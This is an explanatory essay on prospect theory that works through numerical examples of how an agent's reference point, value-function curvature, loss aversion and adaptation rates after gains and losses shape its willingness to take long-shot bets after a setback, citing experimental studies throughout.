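# How the choice and adaptation of a reference point governs an agent's appetite for long shots

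## Reference points, and why a loss can make a long shot attractive

A reference point is the outcome that an agent treats as neutral. Better outcomes count as gains and worse ones as losses. An agent with a reference point judges a result partly by comparing it with another outcome, such as what it has now or what it had before a setback, and the comparison changes how much risk it will take. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky made this idea central to prospect theory, their 1979 account of how people choose between risky options. Designers of artificial agents must also choose a reference point if the reward function scores outcomes as gains and losses, because they have to decide which outcome scores zero.

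Expected utility, the older theory, does not use a reference point. As Barberis explains in *Thirty Years of Prospect Theory in Economics* (2012), an expected-utility agent adds each possible gain or loss to its current wealth, works out the utility of the total, and averages over the probabilities. Two agents with the same utility function, wealth and options will therefore make the same choice. In prospect theory, agents value the gain or loss itself, measured from a reference point. Two agents who both own 64 can then make opposite choices about the same bet if one regards 64 as normal and the other still measures from the 100 it used to have.

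### The value function

Prospect theory replaces utility with a value function, which assigns a number to each gain or loss relative to a reference point, whose own value is zero. The function is concave above the reference point, so each further unit of gain adds less value than the one before. It is convex below, in the loss domain, so each further unit of loss hurts less than the one before. Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, attribute both curves to diminishing sensitivity, the principle that a change matters less the further it is from the reference point. Going from a loss of $100 to a loss of $200 therefore feels much worse than going from a loss of $1,000 to a loss of $1,100.

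The function is also steeper for losses than for gains, a property called loss aversion. Barberis illustrates this with a bet that gives even chances of losing $100 or winning $110, which most people turn down. Their refusal is hard to explain with expected utility, because the bet is favourable on average and the sums are so small relative to a normal person's wealth that the agent should be close to risk-neutral about them.

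Tversky and Kahneman write the function as a power curve with two parameters:

v(x) = x^a for a gain, and v(x) = −λ(−x)^a for a loss.

The exponent a sets the curvature. Both halves are straight lines at a = 1 and bend more as a decreases. The multiplier λ (lambda) is the weight of a loss relative to an equal gain.

Convexity below the reference point makes an agent prefer a risk to a sure loss, which surprises people who think of loss aversion as plain caution. When Tversky and Kahneman asked 25 graduate students to compare gambles with sure amounts, the median student treated an even chance of losing $100 as equivalent to a sure loss of $42, although the average loss was $50. The median student treated an even chance of winning $100 as equivalent to a sure gain of only $36. At probabilities of one half or more, all 25 students were mostly risk-averse about gains and mostly risk-seeking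 about losses.

Part of that pattern comes from probability weighting, another element of prospect theory, in which people overweight small probabilities and underweight large ones. The calculations below use unweighted probabilities, because weighting would make a long shot more attractive wherever the reference point lay and so blur the effect of moving that point. Weighting would also add to the effect of convexity here, since Bosch-Domènech and Silvestre (2006), in *Averting risk in the face of large losses*, note that the two reinforce each other when a loss is very likely. If people do weight probabilities this way, the stakes computed below are therefore too low.

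### A fall from 100 to 64

Suppose an agent's wealth has fallen from 100 to 64, and it can now take a long shot, a bet with a small chance of a large gain and a large chance of a smaller loss. The agent has a 0.1 probability of winning 36, which would bring its wealth back to 100, and a 0.9 probability of losing its stake. A stake of 4 makes the bet fair, since 0.1 × 36 = 0.9 × 4 = 3.6, so a risk-neutral agent would stake up to 4. The most an agent would stake for this chance of winning 36 measures its appetite for long shots.

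Let the value of a gain be its square root, and the value of a loss be minus twice the square root of its size. Jason Collins uses the same function in *prospect theory examples*, a set of teaching exercises, and Li, Liu and Shui (2024) plot the same curve, up to a change of scale, in *Risk Seeking*. The factor of two is realistic, since Brown, Imai and colleagues found an average loss-aversion coefficient of 1.955 in a 2024 meta-analysis of 607 estimates. The square root is there mostly to keep the arithmetic easy, and it curves more than most people's value functions seem to.

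The agent also needs a reference point from which to measure gains and losses. Barberis points out that Kahneman and Tversky gave little guidance on how to choose one, and people differ in the one they use. For now, we assume it is the agent's old wealth of 100.

The agent then starts 36 below its reference point, where the value is −2√36, or −12. A win would raise that to zero, a rise of 12. Losing the fair stake would leave the agent 40 below, where the value is −2√40, or −12.65. The bet therefore gives a one-in-ten chance of a rise of 12 and a nine-in-ten chance of a fall of 0.65. On average it adds 0.62, so the agent accepts. It would accept stakes up to 8.44, a little over twice the fair stake. At that limit, losing lowers the value by 1.33, and nine-tenths of 1.33 equals one-tenth of 12.

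This is gambling for resurrection, which means taking fair or unfair long shots after a setback because they offer a way back. Economists applied the phrase to the American savings and loan institutions of the 1980s, many of which moved into riskier assets as their net worth declined, while federal deposit insurance protected their depositors. The owners of a nearly insolvent lender keep the winnings and leave much of the loss to the insurer, so a bad bet can be good for them however they value money. The agent in the example, by contrast, bears all its losses and overpays anyway. The banking story also holds less widely than its fame suggests. Ben-David, Palvia and Stulz (2019), in *Do Distressed Banks Really Gamble for Resurrection?*, studied two periods that include financial crises, 1985–1994 and 2005–2014, and found that distressed banks did the opposite, slowing their lending, issuing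 equity and cutting dividends.

### What sets the largest acceptable stake

The figure of 8.44 is one case of a general formula. Let d be the agent's distance below its reference point, p the chance of winning, and s the stake, and let a win carry the agent exactly to the reference point. Declining the bet has value −λd^a. Accepting it has value zero with probability p and −λ(d + s)^a otherwise. At the largest acceptable stake the two are equal:

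λd^a = (1 − p) × λ(d + s)^a

Dividing by λ, taking the root and solving for s gives

s = d × [(1 − p)^(−1/a) − 1]

With p = 0.1 and a = 0.5 the bracket is 1/0.81 − 1, or 0.2346, and 36 times that is 8.44.

Loss aversion doesn't affect how much the agent will risk on this bet. Every outcome is a loss or exactly neutral, so λ multiplies both sides of the equation and cancels. An agent that weighs losses ten times as heavily as gains will risk the same 8.44 as one that weighs them equally. Greater loss aversion makes losing the bet feel worse, but it makes staying at 64 feel worse by the same factor.

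λ stops cancelling out once a win would carry the agent past its reference point. If the prize doubles to 72, the fair stake is 8, and the agent with λ = 2 will risk up to 13. The agent with λ = 1 will risk up to 17.8, and the agent with λ = 4 up to 10.7. The part of the prize that takes the agent above 100 counts as a gain, and a more loss-averse agent gives that gain less weight relative to the stake. All three agents will still risk more than the fair stake.

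The formula also makes s proportional to d. An agent twice as far below its reference point will risk twice as much for the same chance of getting all the way back, so each loss raises the amount it will risk next. If the agent pays its maximum of 8.44 and loses, it has 55.56 left, which is 44.44 below the reference point, and it will risk 10.43 for another one-in-ten chance of returning to 100. If it keeps paying its maximum and loses its first four gambles, which happens about two times in three, it has 16.4 left and would accept a stake of 19.6, more than it owns. This assumes that the reference point stays at 100. If the agent came to regard its reduced wealth as normal, its losses would no longer keep raising the stake it would accept.

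Hu, Obłój and Zhou (2021) find something similar in *When to Quit Gambling, if You Must!*, which models a casino gambler who can take a fair one-dollar bet each round until a deadline. The gambler measures gains and losses against the wealth they brought into the casino. A naive gambler, who doesn't foresee abandoning the original plan, quits after winning but never after losing. Convexity is only part of the reason, because the model also includes probability weighting.

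The formula doesn't favor long shots in particular, though. At even odds, the fair stake for a win of 36 is 36, but the formula gives 108, which is three times the fair stake and more than the agent has. If the agent could choose between the fair even bet and the fair long shot, it would take the even bet, which raises its average value by 3.5, compared with 0.62 for the long shot. It turns to long shots because they require a smaller stake. With only 4 to put down, it cannot get an even chance of winning 36 from anyone who prices bets fairly. The best it can get is one chance in ten. The larger the agent's loss relative to what it can still afford to lose, the longer the odds on any fair bet that could recover that loss.

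### Convexity rather than loss aversion

Loss aversion alone never makes this agent overpay for a long shot, however much it dislikes its loss. If we keep the loss-aversion factor of two but remove the curvature, a loss of x has value −2x. Winning 36 then adds 72 in value and losing s subtracts 2s, so the largest acceptable stake is 4, exactly the fair price. Loss aversion also makes the agent cautious about any bet that reaches into gains. For the prize of 72, it will risk only 6, against a fair stake of 8.

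The agent overpays because the slope of the square-root function differs along the curve. Between 64 and 100, the function gains 12 units of value over 36 units of wealth, or a third of a unit of value per unit of wealth. Just below 64 the curve is flatter, and the next 4 units of wealth are worth only about 0.16 each. The agent values each unit of wealth it could regain roughly twice as much as each unit it puts at risk, so it pays about double.

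Li and colleagues reach the same result in a fuller setting, where an investor splits wealth between a safe asset and a risky one. They call the investor "under the water" if putting everything in the safe asset would leave final wealth below the reference point. Such an investor takes a large position, either buying the risky asset heavily or betting heavily against it, even when the asset offers no extra return for its risk. Medium-sized positions are never optimal, because a modest win would probably still leave the investor below the reference point. An investor who would reach the reference point exactly by holding only the safe asset buys none of the risky one. The risk-seeking disappears when Li and colleagues replace the curved function with two straight lines but keep the loss aversion.

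Loss aversion does limit position size in their model. If it falls below a certain threshold, no finite position is large enough for the investor, because larger bets offer ever larger gains and the possible losses carry too little weight to offset them.

So the strength of the urge to gamble depends on how curved people's value functions are below the reference point, and here the evidence is less dramatic than the square root. Tversky and Kahneman's students had a median exponent of 0.88. Imai, Nunnari and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-Analysis of Risk-Taking Propensities*, pooled 812 estimates from 166 papers and arrived at an average equivalent to an exponent of 0.71 for losses. The stake for the one-in-ten chance of winning 36 changes accordingly:

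| Exponent for losses | Largest acceptable stake | Multiple of the fair stake |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (running example) | 8.44 | 2.11 |
| 0.71 (Imai and colleagues, average) | 5.76 | 1.44 |
| 0.88 (Tversky and Kahneman, median) | 4.58 | 1.14 |
| 1 (straight line) | 4.00 | 1.00 |
| 1.2 (concave over losses) | 3.30 | 0.83 |

The last row is plausible. About a quarter of the loss estimates that Imai and colleagues collected (24.3%) are concave, and an agent with such a function would refuse the long shot even at a fair price. The estimates also vary a great deal between studies, and the best single predictor of an estimate is how the experimenters asked the question. Studies in which people compare a gamble with a list of sure amounts find much less curvature than studies with simple two-way choices. Tversky and Kahneman used lists of sure amounts, which may partly explain why their estimate is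 so close to linear. The direction of the effect is therefore better established than its size, and the square-root agent illustrates the effect clearly but is not typical. Similar behaviour can also arise without a convex value function. Chen (2026), in *Prospect-Theory Behavior from Bellman Optimality in MDPs with Catastrophic States*, derives it for a risk-neutral agent that has linear rewards and is close to ruin.

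The case for risk-seeking is weaker still when losses are very large. Bosch-Domènech and Silvestre question whether people are drawn to risk at all when a loss is highly probable. Barberis argues that someone who stands to lose a large share of their wealth will be very sensitive to any further loss, whereas a convex value function implies the opposite. His objection is strongest towards the end of the losing streak in the running example, where the formula makes the agent willing to stake its last 16.4 on a one-in-ten chance. A real person might well have stopped two or three bets earlier.

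## Current wealth, starting wealth and the guaranteed minimum

The agent kept gambling through its losing streak because it still measured its wealth from 100. Prospect theory usually takes the status quo as the reference point, but after a setback "status quo" can mean three different amounts. The current status quo is the agent's wealth now, the lagged status quo is its wealth before the setback, and the refusal-based status quo is the wealth it will have if it turns down the gamble.

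Dean's lecture slides, *Reference Point Effects* (2022), list what you currently have and what you get if you do nothing as separate candidates for the reference point. In 1952, well before prospect theory, Harry Markowitz measured gains and losses from "customary wealth" and admitted that he had no formula for it when it differed from present wealth (Baillon, Bleichrodt and Spinu, *Searching for the Reference Point*, 2020). Kahneman and Tversky usually used current assets, but they remarked in 1979 that a person who has not made peace with their losses is likely to accept gambles they would otherwise refuse. In the running example, making peace means moving the reference point from 100 down to 64.

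### The same bet from 64 and from 100

If the reference point is 64, winning 36 has a value of √36, or 6, and a one-in-ten chance of it is worth 0.6. Losing a stake s reduces value by 2√s and has probability 0.9, so the expected reduction is 1.8√s. The two are equal when √s is one third, so the largest acceptable stake is 0.11. With a reference point of 100, the largest acceptable stake was 8.44, about 76 times as much. The agent's wealth, options and value function are the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from which outcomes it counts as losses. An agent that has adjusted only halfway, to a reference point of 82, will still stake up to 6.50.

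Loss aversion now matters, because the stake is a loss and the prize is a gain. For a prize W and a chance p of winning it, the largest acceptable stake is

s = W × [p / (λ(1 − p))]^(1/a)

Loss aversion alone, with straight lines instead of curves, would lower the stake from the fair 4 to 2, and curvature alone would lower it to 0.44. Diminishing sensitivity made the agent reckless when it measured from 100. It makes the same agent timid from 64, because the small stake lies on the steep part of the curve and most of the large prize on the flat part. The square root exaggerates both effects. With Tversky and Kahneman's exponent of 0.88, the stakes are 1.35 from 64 and 4.58 from 100, still on opposite sides of the fair price.

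Dean describes an experiment that changed whether outcomes were presented as gains or losses but kept the final amounts the same. One group received 3,500 agoras (small Israeli coins) and then chose between another 500 for certain and an even chance of gaining 1,500 or losing 500. The other group received nothing in advance and chose between 4,000 for certain and an even chance of 5,000 or 3,000. In the first group 38% gambled, compared with 54% in the second. The first group seems to have treated the 3,500 as its own almost at once, which turned the low outcome into a loss. Refusing the gamble left both groups with 4,000, so a reference point at that amount would predict no difference between them.

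### The security level

Refusing the long shot leaves the agent with 64, so the current and refusal-based reference points have been the same so far. They differ when the agent will be worse off whatever it does. Suppose the agent has 64 and receives a bill for 20. It can pay and keep 44, or it can go to court, with a 0.1 chance of owing nothing and a 0.9 chance of owing the 20 plus legal costs. The legal costs are its stake, and the gamble is fair when they are 2.22.

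| Reference point | Largest acceptable stake |
|---|---|
| 100 (starting wealth) | 2.49 |
| 64 (current wealth) | 4.69 |
| 44 (what it keeps if it pays) | 0.06 |

An agent that has completely accepted its fall to 64 is now the keenest to gamble, because it sees the bill as a fresh loss that winning in court would erase. For an agent that still uses 100 as its reference point, 44 and 64 both lie well down the flat part of the curve, where it is closer to neutral about risk. So using current wealth as the reference point removes the urge to win back old losses, but not the urge to gamble to avoid a new one.

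The third row is also an example of a security level, or MaxMin, which is the best of the available options' worst outcomes. Baillon and colleagues illustrate it with a choice between an even chance of 100 or nothing and a gamble that pays 75 a quarter of the time and 25 otherwise. The worst outcomes are 0 and 25, so the security level is 25, and 75 and 100 count as gains while 0 counts as a loss. They trace the rule to experiments by Hershey and Schoemaker in 1985, in which people comparing a gamble with a sure sum seemed to measure the gamble's outcomes from that sum. Patients' decisions show similar reasoning. When van Osch and colleagues asked people in 2006 to think aloud about a choice between a certain lifespan and a gamble, they most often talked about the years they could gain or lose relative to the certain lifespan. The status quo and the security level together account for more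 than 60% of Baillon and colleagues' subjects.

With this reference point, at least one option never contains a loss. The option whose worst outcome equals the security level R has no outcome below R, so its value is zero or more. The agent therefore never has to choose among options that all have negative value, and it will accept a different option only if the possible gains make up for the possible losses after λ has magnified them. Baillon and colleagues also tested MinMax, the bold counterpart, which uses the smallest of the options' best outcomes as the reference point. By the same reasoning, the option with that best outcome never contains a gain.

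The proof holds however bad the options are, because the reference point falls with them. When the agent pays the bill, its wealth falls from 64 to 44 and it registers no loss. This makes it calmer in court, but it also means the value function doesn't reflect how much worse off the agent is.

Even with the security level, the agent can be tempted by the opposite of a long shot, a likely small gain with a small chance of disaster. The value function is still convex below R, so a large loss counts less than in proportion to its size. The square-root agent with 64 would stake all 64 for a 0.9 chance of winning 4, although the fair stake is 36. Milder curvature removes the problem in this example, because with an exponent of 0.88 the agent would risk only about 22.

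### Feelings about the sure thing

Mellers and Yin (2023), in *Reference-Point Theory*, also place the reference point at what a person gets by refusing the gamble, but they don't assume that people feel neutral about it. In their account, someone who feels good about this sure option will usually be loss-averse, while someone who feels bad about it will often be "gain seeking", meaning that an improvement affects them more than an equal decline. They asked people to choose between the sure option and a gamble, and to rate both, as well as the possible outcomes, from −5 to 5. From the ratings they also estimated how much weight each person gave to the worst outcome.

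The first study offered a choice between a sure job and a risky one, such as a job with an average winter temperature of 40°F and one with an even chance of 20°F or 60°F. The second used Tversky and Kahneman's disease problem, where people choose between a programme with a certain result and a gamble, with the outcomes described as either lives saved or lives lost. The third offered hypothetical even bets of between $5 and $500.

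| Study | Participants | Chose the sure option, feeling good about it | Chose the sure option, feeling bad about it | Choices predicted by Mellers and Yin | Choices predicted by prospect theory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs | 776 | 80% | 56% | 85% | 74% |
| Disease problem | 630 | 80% | 41% | 83% | 73% |
| Even bets | 1,200 | 80% | 36% | 78% | 59% |

The comparison in the last two columns gives Mellers and Yin's theory an advantage. The theory predicts that people choose whichever option they rate more highly, and asking for that rating is close to asking for the choice. Prospect theory had to make one prediction for everyone who saw the same problem. In the job and betting studies, people also chose before they rated their feelings, so some may have given refusal a low rating because they had just decided to gamble.

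The job study gives some causal evidence, because Mellers and Yin randomly assigned people to a better or a worse sure job. Their figures imply that the worse job reduced the share who played safe by about eight percentage points. This effect is in the predicted direction but much smaller than the 24-point gap between people who felt good and people who felt bad.

This account can explain gambling after a setback without putting the reference point at 100. An agent that feels bad about having 64 will be drawn to a gamble that might improve its position. Mellers and Yin point out that prospect theory could produce the same pattern if the reference point could slide along the value curve. On the curve centred on 100, going from 64 up to 68 adds 0.69 and going down to 60 subtracts 0.65, so the agent is gain-seeking there. Feeling bad about the outcome of refusing the gamble therefore has much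 the same effect as keeping the reference point at 100.

### The safest option

*Ordered Reference Dependent Choice* (Lim, 2019) uses the safest available option, which may itself be a gamble, as the reference point. This reference determines which utility function the agent uses for the whole choice, rather than dividing outcomes into gains and losses. The safer the reference, the more concave the function and the more risk-averse the agent. With that function, the agent maximises expected utility in the ordinary way.

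Lim's theory can explain a well-known pair of choices. People tend to prefer 3,000 for certain to a 0.8 chance of 4,000, but they tend to prefer a 0.2 chance of 4,000 to a 0.25 chance of 3,000. If the utility of nothing is 0 and the utility of 4,000 is 1, the first choice requires the utility of 3,000 to be above 0.8 and the second requires it to be below 0.8, so no single utility function can produce both. In Lim's theory, the agent uses a more concave function in the first choice because a certain payment is available. The theory rules out the opposite pair of choices, so an experiment could contradict it.

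Lim and Ravaioli (2021), in *Avoiding Risk in the Lab*, tested the idea on 55 people, who each made 120 choices among even-chance lotteries. Given two lotteries, people chose the safer one 63% of the time. When the experimenters added a third option that was safer still, people chose one of the two safer options 73% to 76% of the time. Adding a riskier option had no detectable effect. Part of the increase may be noise, since anyone who picked the new safe option by mistake was counted as cautious. If a guaranteed sum had drawn choices from the other two options in proportion to their original shares, the safe share would have risen to about 67%. Better evidence is that when people switched between the original two lotteries after the guaranteed sum was added, 71% of the switches were towards the safer one.

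Lim and Ravaioli also fitted prospect theory to the choices, with the security level as the reference point, and estimated a loss aversion of 1.85. A safer option raises the best guaranteed outcome, which makes the low prize of the risky lottery a larger loss, while a riskier option leaves the guaranteed outcome unchanged. The security level can therefore explain the asymmetry as well as Lim's changing utility function. The experiment involved small winnings and no setback, so it doesn't show whether a guaranteed minimum would restrain someone who is trying to win back a loss.

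### When no option is safe

These accounts give different answers when no option is free of risk. Suppose the agent in the running example has a one-in-a-million chance of losing everything, whatever it does. The worst outcome of every option is then zero, so the security level falls from 64 to zero and nothing counts as a loss. The proof therefore still holds. But the largest acceptable stake for the original long shot rises from 0.11 to 3.51, although the agent's prospects have hardly changed. This happens because the rule ignores probabilities, so even a remote disaster can set the reference point.

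Mellers and Yin limit their theory to choices that include a sure thing, and suggest extending it by making the less risky option the reference point. If that option carried only a one-in-a-million risk, this would change very little. But suppose the agent's 64 is in shares that will soon be worth either 60 or 68, with equal chances. An agent who refuses the long shot still holds a gamble. The agent can feel good or bad about the shares as a whole, but they don't give a single sum from which to measure gains and losses.

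Lim's model needs only a ranking of the options by safety. At the fair stake, the long shot leaves the agent with 100 or 60, while the shares leave it with 68 or 60. Both average 64, but the long shot's outcomes are more spread out, so the shares are safer and serve as the reference. When the averages differ, this test cannot rank the options, and which option the agent treats as safest may have to be inferred from its choices. An earlier model by Bleichrodt and Schmidt switches utility functions only when a riskless option is present, and Lim objects that the slightest uncertainty would then reverse a choice. Lim and Ravaioli's results support the objection. When they replaced the guaranteed sum with a lottery that paid ten cents more or ten cents less, people were just as cautious.

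The 100 that the agent used to own plays no role in either Lim's theory or the security level, so two agents with the same tastes and options will choose alike, even if one has just lost 36 and the other has never had more than 64. That would suit a designer who wants past losses to have no influence, but it may not describe people. Mellers and Yin cite a 2020 study by Abatayo and Lynham of fishers on a remote Philippine island after a typhoon had destroyed coral reefs and reduced fish stocks. Fishers hit directly by the typhoon were more risk-seeking than those it had spared, though the typhoon may have changed their wealth and prospects as well as their reference points.

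## How quickly the reference point moves after gains and after losses

After its fall from 100 to 64, the agent will stake up to 8.44 on the long shot if it still measures from 100, but only up to 0.11 if it measures from 64. Most people presumably shift their reference point from the old level towards the new one as they get used to a loss. The speed of that shift determines how long a setback keeps them gambling. It also matters whether they get used to losses as quickly as to gains.

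### A rule with two rates

Let R be the reference point and x the agent's wealth at the end of a period. The agent then updates its reference point to

R + u(x − R) if x is above R, and R + w(x − R) if x is below R.

The adaptation rate u is the share of the gap between its reference point and its wealth that the agent closes after an outcome above the reference point, and w is the share it closes after an outcome below. Both lie between 0 and 1. If both are 1, the reference point is always current wealth, and if both are 0, it stays at starting wealth. If u = 1 and w = 0, it is the highest wealth reached so far. If the rates are equal and strictly between 0 and 1, it is an average of past wealth that gives less weight to older values.

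If the agent's wealth stays at 64, the speed at which the reference point adjusts depends only on w. Each period leaves a share 1 − w of the gap between the reference point and wealth, so after t periods the reference point is 64 + 36(1 − w)^t. The half-life of the gap is ln 0.5 / ln(1 − w), which is about 6.6 periods when w is 0.1 and exactly one period when w is 0.5.

| Periods since the fall | Reference point, w = 0.1 | Largest acceptable stake | Reference point, w = 0.5 | Largest acceptable stake |
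|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 8.44 | 100 | 8.44 |
| 1 | 96.4 | 8.94 | 82 | 6.50 |
| 2 | 93.2 | 8.60 | 73 | 4.12 |
| 3 | 90.2 | 8.16 | 68.5 | 2.62 |
| 5 | 85.3 | 7.22 | 65.1 | 1.14 |
| 10 | 76.6 | 5.13 | 64.0 | 0.26 |
| 14 | 72.2 | 3.88 | 64.0 | 0.15 |

Closing half the gap lowers the stake by less than a quarter, because the agent is still on the flat part of the value curve. It goes on paying more than the fair 4 until it has closed about three quarters of the gap, which takes three periods at the faster rate and fourteen at the slower one. (The slight rise in the first period at the slower rate is a quirk of the square root, which is extremely steep just above the reference point, where a win now lands. It all but vanishes with milder curvature.)

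The square root also overstates how long the urge to gamble lasts. With Tversky and Kahneman's exponent of 0.88, the agent stops overpaying once its reference point has closed about 29% of the gap. That takes four periods at a rate of 0.1 and one at 0.5. Both calculations assume no further losses, each of which would open a new gap.

### How unequal rates turn an average outcome into a loss

Suppose now that the agent has had no setback. Its wealth each period is 10 above or 10 below its average, with equal chances. If R is the distance of the reference point above average wealth, a good period raises it by u(10 − R) and a bad one lowers it by w(10 + R). The two balance when

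R = 10 × (u − w)/(u + w).

When outcomes are equally likely to be +10 or −10, the reference point's resting place depends on u, the rate at which it adjusts after gains, and w, the rate after losses. If the rates are equal, it settles at the average outcome, 0. If u is three times w, it settles at +5, so a good period counts as a gain of 5, a bad one as a loss of 15, and an average outcome as a loss of 5. With this ratio, the reference point stays close to +5 if the rates are small and swings more if they are larger, but its long-run average is still +5. For other distributions of outcomes, it settles where u times the average gain equals w times the average loss, with both averages taken over all periods and a zero entered for any period without a gain or a loss, respectively.

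So an agent that adapts faster to gains can stay permanently in the loss domain without ever becoming poorer. If its wealth averages 100 and its reference point is 105, then at 100 it will stake up to 1.17 for a one-in-ten chance of winning 5, more than twice the fair stake of 0.56. For the usual prize of 36 it will stake up to 2.81, which is less than the fair stake but about 25 times what it would stake if its reference point were 100.

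### Measuring the shift after a gain and after a loss

Arkes, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2007), in *Reference Point Adaptation*, asked finance students to imagine buying a share for $30 and learning a month later that it had risen to $36. The students then named the price that would make them just as happy again the following month. A student whose reference point was still $30 should answer $36, and one whose reference point had moved to $36 should answer $42. The 138 answers averaged $40.24, which implies that the reference point had risen by $4.24. Another 141 students imagined a fall to $24 and named the price that would make them just as sad again. Their answers averaged $21.49, which implies that the reference point had fallen by only $2.51. The reference point therefore moved by 0.71 of the gain (u) and 0.42 of the loss (w).

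In a further experiment, 100 students traded for real money. Each stock had a purchase price of $20, had since risen to $26 or fallen to $14, and would move another $4 up or down on a coin flip. Before the flip, the students named the lowest price at which they would sell. The experimenters drew a random offer and bought the stock if the offer was at least that price, which made it best to answer honestly. Arkes and colleagues calculated which reference point would make a prospect-theory agent indifferent between selling at the named price and waiting for the flip. By this measure, reference points shifted by $5.75 after the $6 gain and $5.13 after the $6 loss, so u is 0.96 and w is 0.86.

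The students adapted more to gains than to losses in both experiments, but the two values of w lead to opposite predictions about gambling. The fair stake in the running example is 4. One period after its fall, the agent would stake up to 7.15 if w were 0.42, but only up to 2.88 if w were 0.86.

The higher rate found with real money depends heavily on how curved the value function is assumed to be. Arkes and colleagues used an exponent of 0.2, which bends the function far more than a square root does, because with higher exponents some asking prices had no solution for the reference point. With an exponent of 0.88 and their loss aversion of 2.25, prospect theory can explain asking prices for the losing stock only between about $12.30 and $14.40, even though the stock could be worth either $10 or $18 after the flip. An exponent of 0.2 explains nearly every answer, but only by putting the reference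 point within a few cents of almost any asking price. A student who just asked for the stock's average value of $14 would therefore count as fully adapted.

The equation can also have two solutions. An asking price of $15.23 fits a reference point of $15.24 (about 80% adaptation) and one of $20 (no adaptation) equally well. The students probably asked for more, relative to the stock's average value, after a loss than after a gain. That suggests they were more willing to take the risk after a loss, but it doesn't show how quickly they adapted.

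Arkes, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2008), in *A Cross-Cultural Study of Reference Point Adaptation*, ran similar experiments in China, South Korea and the United States. They pooled the Chinese and Korean students' answers, which did not differ significantly.

| Experiment | Students | Shift after a $6 gain | Shift after a $6 loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire, 2007 | American | 4.24 | 2.51 |
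| Questionnaire, 2008 | American | 3.63 | 2.56 |
| Questionnaire, 2008 | Chinese and Korean | 6.15 | 4.21 |
| Real money, 2007 | American | 5.75 | 5.13 |
| Real money, 2008 | American | 6.62 | 4.92 |
| Real money, 2008 | Chinese and Korean | 6.65 | 5.54 |

Three of the shifts after a gain are larger than the gain itself, which would put the reference point above the stock's new price. If the reference point only closed the gap between itself and the new price, it could not end up above that price. Some of the students may have had in mind a price they hoped for rather than a neutral one.

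The cross-cultural study also measured curvature directly, with average exponents of 0.84 for the Americans and 0.97 for the Asian students. With those exponents, Arkes and colleagues could find a reference point for only 20–30% of the answers, so they used an exponent of 0.5 instead. The difference between gains and losses appeared under every combination of curvature and loss aversion they tried, so it is much better established than either rate.

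Arkes and colleagues explain the difference by how each shift feels. Raising the reference point after a gain lets a person enjoy part of the gain at once and puts the next gain on a steeper part of the curve. Lowering it after a loss means accepting the loss now and feeling the next one at full strength. But they calculate that a person who wanted only to feel as good as possible would raise the reference point from $20 to $22 for the winning stock and leave it at $20 for the losing stock, and the measured shifts are much larger. They suggest that a sense of reality moves the reference point further towards the current price. This is plausible, but it leaves the theory without a definite prediction for either rate.

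They also argue that faster adaptation to gains would eventually move the reference point to the past peak. Under the two-rate rule, this happens only if w is close to zero compared with u. With outcomes of plus or minus 10, the reference point would settle at +2.6 using their questionnaire rates and at only +0.6 using the rates from their first money experiment. If people do measure from past peaks, the difference between the two adaptation rates is too small to explain it.

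### The lasting weight of the first price

The two-rate rule assumes that the agent closes the same share of the gap in every period, which an experiment with one price change cannot test. In *Reference Point Formation Over Time*, Baucells, Weber and Welfens (2007) showed 63 price paths, up to ten prices long, to 55 students in Mannheim. The students imagined that they had bought a stock at the first price and then gone on holiday, where they could watch it but not trade. For each path, they named the selling price at which they would feel neither happy nor unhappy.

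Many of the paths came in pairs that differed in only one respect. One pair had the same current, highest, lowest and average prices, but one path began at €250 and the other at €150. The average answers were €235 and €182, so a €100 difference in purchase price produced a €53 difference in the reference point. Across all the paths, the purchase price had a weight of about 50% and the current price about 30%, while the prices in between shared the remaining 20%.

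A constant adaptation rate cannot produce these weights. In paths of six to ten prices, the students gave the current price a weight of 34% and the first price 47%. An agent with an adaptation rate of 0.34 would also give the current price 34%, but its weight on the first price would fall to 13% by the sixth price and 2% by the tenth. *Reference-Point Formation and Updating*, the version Baucells, Weber and Welfens published in 2011, concludes that reference prices are not recursive, meaning that people do not simply adjust yesterday's reference point towards today's price.

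The difference is large for the agent that has fallen to 64. The formula that Baucells and colleagues fitted to their data puts its reference point at 86.4 as soon as it falls, more than a third of the way down. After that the reference point moves much more slowly. When the agent has seen ten values, the original 100 and nine of 64, its reference point is still 80.4 and it will stake up to 6.13. After a hundred values it will still stake up to 4.52, which is more than the fair price. That last figure is an extrapolation, since no one in the data saw more than ten prices, but it shows how a person could adjust quickly at first and still never adapt fully to a loss.

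The reference point also moved somewhat more after a temporary price rise than after a temporary fall. When the price went from €200 to €250 and back, the average reference point was €6.11 higher than when the price stayed at €200. A fall to €150 and back lowered it by €4.15.

The averages also combine different kinds of people. When Baucells and colleagues grouped the students by their answers, 16 relied mainly on the purchase price, 8 mainly on the current price, and 30 on a mixture. If 42% of people adapted completely and 58% not at all, the average w would be 0.42. A person with that w would stake 7.15, but those who adapted completely would stake 0.11 and the rest 8.44, for an average of about 5.

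### Do stated reference points predict choices?

All of this evidence except the money experiments relies on what people say about their feelings, and small changes in the question affect their answers. In a pretest, Baucells and colleagues asked for the selling price that would be neither a gain nor a loss, and the students almost always named the purchase price, apparently because they took "gain" and "loss" in the accounting sense. When the question was about happiness, the other prices also influenced the answers. An earlier version of the work, also called *Reference point formation over time*, reports that the results depend on the question.

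Lee, Kräussl and colleagues (2010), in *Why Do Investors Sell Losers?*, doubt that people can answer either kind of question well. They argue that it is hard to name a price that would make you feel neither happy nor unhappy, and that the questions Arkes and colleagues used require people to compare an imagined feeling with a remembered one. People also tend to underestimate how quickly they will get over bad events, so the questionnaires may understate w and exaggerate the difference between gains and losses.

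Lee and colleagues asked 111 students at a Dutch university to make a series of decisions about an imaginary stock. The stock lost 5% to 40% of its value over one, three or five periods, stayed roughly level for two or four more, and then fell again. In each period, the students named the price that would satisfy them and the price at which they would sell, then chose whether to hold or sell the stock. Lee and colleagues treated falls in the two named prices as falls in the reference point.

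The students adapted more after larger losses and after a longer time in a losing position. The size of the loss had a much stronger effect than time, with standardised coefficients of 0.517 and 0.096 respectively. The experiment lasted only one laboratory session, though, so it provides little evidence about how real investors adapt over the weeks or months they might hold a losing stock.

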